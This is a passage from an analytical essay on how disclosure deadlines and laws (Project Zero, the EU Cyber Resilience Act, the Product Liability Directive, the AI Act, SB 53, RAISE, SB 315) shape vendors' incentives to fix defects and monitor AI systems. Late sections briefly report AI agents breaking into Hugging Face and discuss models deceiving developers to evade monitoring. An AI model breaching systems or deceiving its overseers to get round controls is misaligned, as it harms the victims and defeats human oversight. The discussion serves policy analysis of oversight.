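Computing cost doesn't appear to have decided any of these six cases. OpenAI most likely held back its watermark because it feared losing users, and it gave users' approval of GPT-4o more weight than testers' doubts. OpenAI cited privacy and the harm from false alarms as its reasons for limiting what it did about people who might hurt themselves or others, but the plaintiffs in both sets of lawsuits allege that commercial interests or the company's image mattered more. Unclear responsibility probably explains the missing sycophancy test. It may also explain why Copilot's log stayed broken after Bargury's disclosure, but Microsoft hasn't given enough information to confirm this.

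Six cases can't show how often computing cost matters across the industry. They became public through leaks, lawsuits and outside researchers, who are more likely to notice a safeguard that failed than a proposal that engineers rejected as too expensive. Kohli's remark about SynthID suggests that such rejections happen, since a watermark that used much more computing would never have reached Gemini. Price can also limit logging after release. Microsoft charges companies by use for audit records of non-Microsoft AI applications, so a customer trying to save money could leave those applications out of its logs.

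## What law and disclosure deadlines change

Laws and disclosure deadlines make it more expensive to leave a defect unfixed, either because the defect does more harm or because the vendor has to pay for more of that harm. They rarely make the fix itself cheaper.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives the vendor 90 days to fix each flaw. If a fix reaches users in time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, which it can extend if the vendor commits to a fix within another 14 days. Publication raises q in the fix-or-defer inequality, because more attackers know how to use the flaw, and probably raises s, because customers can see that the vendor left it unfixed.

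Google's researchers used to let vendors choose when a flaw would be made public. According to Project Zero (2019), after more than a decade of this, many fixes still took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a flaw makes a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance per day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would stay open for more than 69 days. At 2.5% per day, half would stay open for more than 28 days. Vendors might have hurried to fix some of the published flaws anyway, for instance because attackers were already using them. The estimate also concerns flaws that are already public, whereas a deadline is meant to produce the patch before publication.

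According to Project Zero's records, between February 2015 and July 2025 vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The other 60 became public without a patch. The high fix rate alone is weak evidence that the deadline sped up fixes, since vendors might have been just as quick without one. The timing is better evidence, and it suggests that vendors aimed for the deadline. They fixed 80% of the 298 flaws still open on day 90 within the next two weeks. At the average pace of the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 25%.

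The 2026 results are somewhat worse. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 46 reports from that year whose deadline had passed by November 3. Vendors had closed 37 of them within 90 days and three more within the next two weeks. Six were still open, including five in Google's Android and Pixel products, and two of the Pixel reports dated from March 17. *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that Google, which runs Project Zero and sets the 90-day deadline, also took about 200 days to fix three flaws in its BigWave video component that the team had reported in June 2025.

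The deadline may also help users less than these figures suggest. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put off flaws reported without a deadline to fix the ones it reports. If a team has limited time, a deadline may only change which flaws the team fixes first. Project Zero hopes more researchers will set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by their impact and hire enough people to fix them.

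### When publication does more harm than good

A deadline shortens the time that flaws stay secret and unpatched, but users are in more danger whenever a vendor misses it. Suppose a deadline removes d days of secret exposure per flaw. A share m of flaws miss the deadline and then stay public and unpatched for u days. If attackers use a secret flaw q₀ times a day and a public one q₁ times a day, the deadline reduces the number of attacks when

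d·q₀ > m·u·q₁

If d is 90 days, u is 30 days, and a public flaw attracts 50 times as many attacks as a secret one, the deadline helps as long as vendors miss it for fewer than 6% of flaws. Those three figures are invented. Vendors missed Project Zero's deadline for 3% of flaws from 2015 to 2025. Six of the 46 reports from 2026 (13%) are open, but 46 reports are too few to show a trend.

Project Zero would dispute the factor of 50. It usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker needs for a complete attack. It argues that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have carried out the attack without its help. If publication hardly increases attacks, vendors could miss the deadline quite often before having a deadline did more harm than good.

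AI affects both sides of the comparison. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind the 90-day window no longer hold, including that nobody else has found the same flaw. If other people are also finding the flaw with AI models, q₀ is higher and a shorter deadline makes sense. But if attackers can also turn published details into a working attack within minutes, q₁ is higher and each missed deadline does more damage.

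Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. The company says that models can now help write fixes and that it is seeing more flaws rediscovered. A maintainer who is making progress can request another 14 days under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

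The maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had a backlog of 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic in November, so the share that misses a 30-day deadline could easily be well above Project Zero's 3%. Anthropic had not enforced even the old deadline consistently. It admits that some serious flaws were still undisclosed more than 90 days after it reported them, and it is giving their maintainers 30 more days. Project Zero, by contrast, had made exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 flaws.

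A deadline that passes without consequences gives vendors little reason to hurry. But publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws would put users at risk, because publicity doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix them. Anthropic sends suggested patches where it can and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Those measures probably help an overworked maintainer more than a shorter deadline would.

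### The Cyber Resilience Act

From December 11, 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require connected devices and software to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they reach the EU market. A vendor will no longer be free to sell a product with such a flaw because fixing it would cost more than the vendor expects to lose. It will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, it will have to release security fixes separately from new features, so it can't hold a fix back for the next major version.

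The ban leaves out many known defects. An attacker can't use the browser bug that discards half-written forms, so the ban lets the vendor keep deferring the fix. Vendors may also dispute whether a bug is "exploitable", which the CRA defines as usable by an adversary under practical operational conditions. A vendor could argue, as Microsoft's response center did about the sign-in weakness, that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, at least until somebody demonstrates the attack.

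The ban may also hurt users, since a minor but exploitable flaw could now delay a product that would have been worth having early, as in *Sell First, Fix Later*. The CRA limits this problem by tying its requirements to a risk assessment and letting companies release unfinished software for testing.

Some of the duties have already begun. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any vulnerability in its products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident, even if it sold the product years ago. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it takes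 too long, the authorities can inform them instead. Boeing's silence about the AOA Disagree alert and Microsoft's silence about Copilot's log show why the duty to inform users matters, although neither defect would necessarily have met the CRA's conditions for a report.

A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that fine has an expected cost of €250,000, which is more than many fixes cost.

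It is too early to tell whether the CRA's reporting rules make vendors patch faster. The reporting platform opened in mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), and the European Commission's first assessment of it isn't due until September 2028. Before the CRA, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, and Skadden, in *Get Ready* (2026), expects that the duty to tell regulators may increase pressure to fix flaws. Older research gives this some support. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patched faster when they faced legislative pressure.

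### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases the vendor's share of the loss. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in a contract, so the "as is" clause in a typical software license doesn't protect it from these claims.

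Suppose a heating app has a known fault that causes two house fires a year, each costing $50,000. Over three years the owners lose $300,000. A vendor that bears 5% of this loses $15,000 and would defer a fix costing $35,000. If the owners recovered half of their losses in court, the vendor would lose at least $150,000 and should fix the fault.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for deferring a fix. It can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but this defense fails if the product became unsafe because the manufacturer did not supply a software update within its control. A vendor that postpones a safety fix for years therefore takes on more risk than it did under the old rules.

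Missing logs can count against the manufacturer too. A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging. This weakens a manager's reason to avoid keeping records that could help an opponent in court, but only where another law requires the log.

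The directive leaves out many software losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property and data used only for work don't count. A company that lost $50,000 through a fault in its accounting program could not claim. Courts will also have to decide how the directive applies to chatbots, because it doesn't treat mere information as a product, and a lawyer could argue that a harmful answer is only information.

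### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. The provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on personal data, requires otherwise.

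The Act specifies what a log must contain only for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider works out which events are relevant. It could comply without recording a model's reasoning, for example, if it could show that its other records were enough to identify risks.

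The cost of storage would be a weak objection to this duty. A 200,000-token agent transcript takes up about a megabyte, so a service that produced a million of them a day would accumulate 180 terabytes in six months. Storing that much would cost about $3,600 a month at the hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte per month used earlier. Searching and protecting the records would cost more, but large companies could still easily afford it.

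These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission argued that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. A company that designs its records and tests without the standards might have to redo much of the work once they are published, which would raise the engineering cost E in the inequality.

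Critics such as European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, saw the wider package as a major rollback of people's protections. The effects may outlast the delay, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could install a hiring system in 2027 and use it for years without the logs required of later systems.

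The argument about standards is reasonable for duties such as testing a system's accuracy, where companies need to know which test the authorities will accept. It is less convincing for logging, because a company can start recording and keeping basic events before it knows the ideal format, and a record in an awkward format is better than none. Lawmakers delayed all the duties together, but they could have kept a simple, cheap duty to retain logs and postponed the more expensive ones.

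### California, New York and Illinois

The delay doesn't affect the AI Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have had to evaluate them and report serious incidents since August 2025. Some US states now impose similar duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident. The first two are death or injury resulting from stolen model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and death or injury resulting from a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious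 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This threshold is high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so their actions would count only under the fourth definition, and whether they fit it is debatable. Europe's rules may have a different gap. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they may not cover the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the work in the breach.

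New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than nine hours, so publicity about a violation may matter more than the fine.

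A fast report lets officials and other developers learn from a failure. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents only after OpenAI's July disclosure. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack OpenAI disclosed, and a legal duty to report matters most when no victim has noticed anything. Neither state's deadline would have stopped agents that did most of their damage within a day.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws has been in force long enough to show whether it changes how developers monitor their systems.

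### The incentive not to look

A company can't report an incident it never detects, so a duty to report may make monitoring less attractive. If each report costs the company R in legal work, lawsuits and bad publicity, the condition for buying a monitor becomes

s·q·d·A + I > C + q·d·R

The company in the earlier example had one serious break-in every five years. A monitor that caught half of them was worth $200,000 a year and cost $150,000. If each report costs the company $600,000, the duty to report adds 0.2 × 0.5 × $600,000 = $60,000 a year to the cost of the monitor. The total is then $210,000, which is $10,000 more than the benefit. The company is better off without the monitor, assuming that the incidents it would have caught never come to light another way.

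A penalty for having no monitor can reverse this. If the company faced a 2% annual chance of a $1 million fine, the monitor would be worth another $20,000 a year, enough to make it worth buying again. Lawmakers can also reduce R, for example by keeping reports confidential or by being more lenient with companies that report promptly.

The CRA's current rules are the clearest example of the problem. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the duty to report depends on what a manufacturer knows, and that manufacturers don't have to search their older products for exploited flaws. They can't rely on staying ignorant, because a customer complaint or a newspaper article can make them aware. But for more than a year, a manufacturer that looks hard for attacks will have more to report than one that waits for complaints. This changes in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to test their products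 regularly, and the products will have to record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out.

| Law | Reporting | Duty to look | Systems used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, since September 2026 | Regular tests and activity records, from December 2027 | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Logs and monitoring, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covered if the company uses them for a high-risk purpose, but not during research and testing |
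| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, since August 2025 | Model evaluations | Doubtful if the model is unreleased |
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days, since January 2026 | Mostly what the developer's own safety framework promises | Covered for catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Mostly what the developer's own safety framework promises | Probably covered, since the law largely follows California's |
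| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Independent audits, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |

SB 53 is unusual because it directly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how they identify critical incidents, and they must follow what they publish. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. But the law sets no minimum for how much activity a monitor must cover, so a developer can comply by promising to read only a small sample of its records and then doing so.

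SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes it harder for managers to stay unaware of a gap their staff have noticed. If OpenAI's employees did warn that the company wasn't monitoring its tests adequately, as The New York Times reported, this protection could matter more than the 15-day deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing to suggest that either left its evaluations poorly monitored to avoid having to report incidents, although a company would be unlikely to disclose such a motive. Both extended their monitoring in 2026 while SB 53 was in force, so the duty to report didn't outweigh their reasons to monitor. The incentive to avoid finding incidents may be stronger at a developer that has had no public incident and would gain little credit for finding one.

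Audits could weaken this incentive if the auditor tests the monitoring, such as by staging attacks and counting how many are flagged to a person. An auditor who only compares a developer's records with its written promises would approve one that promised very little and detected no attacks.
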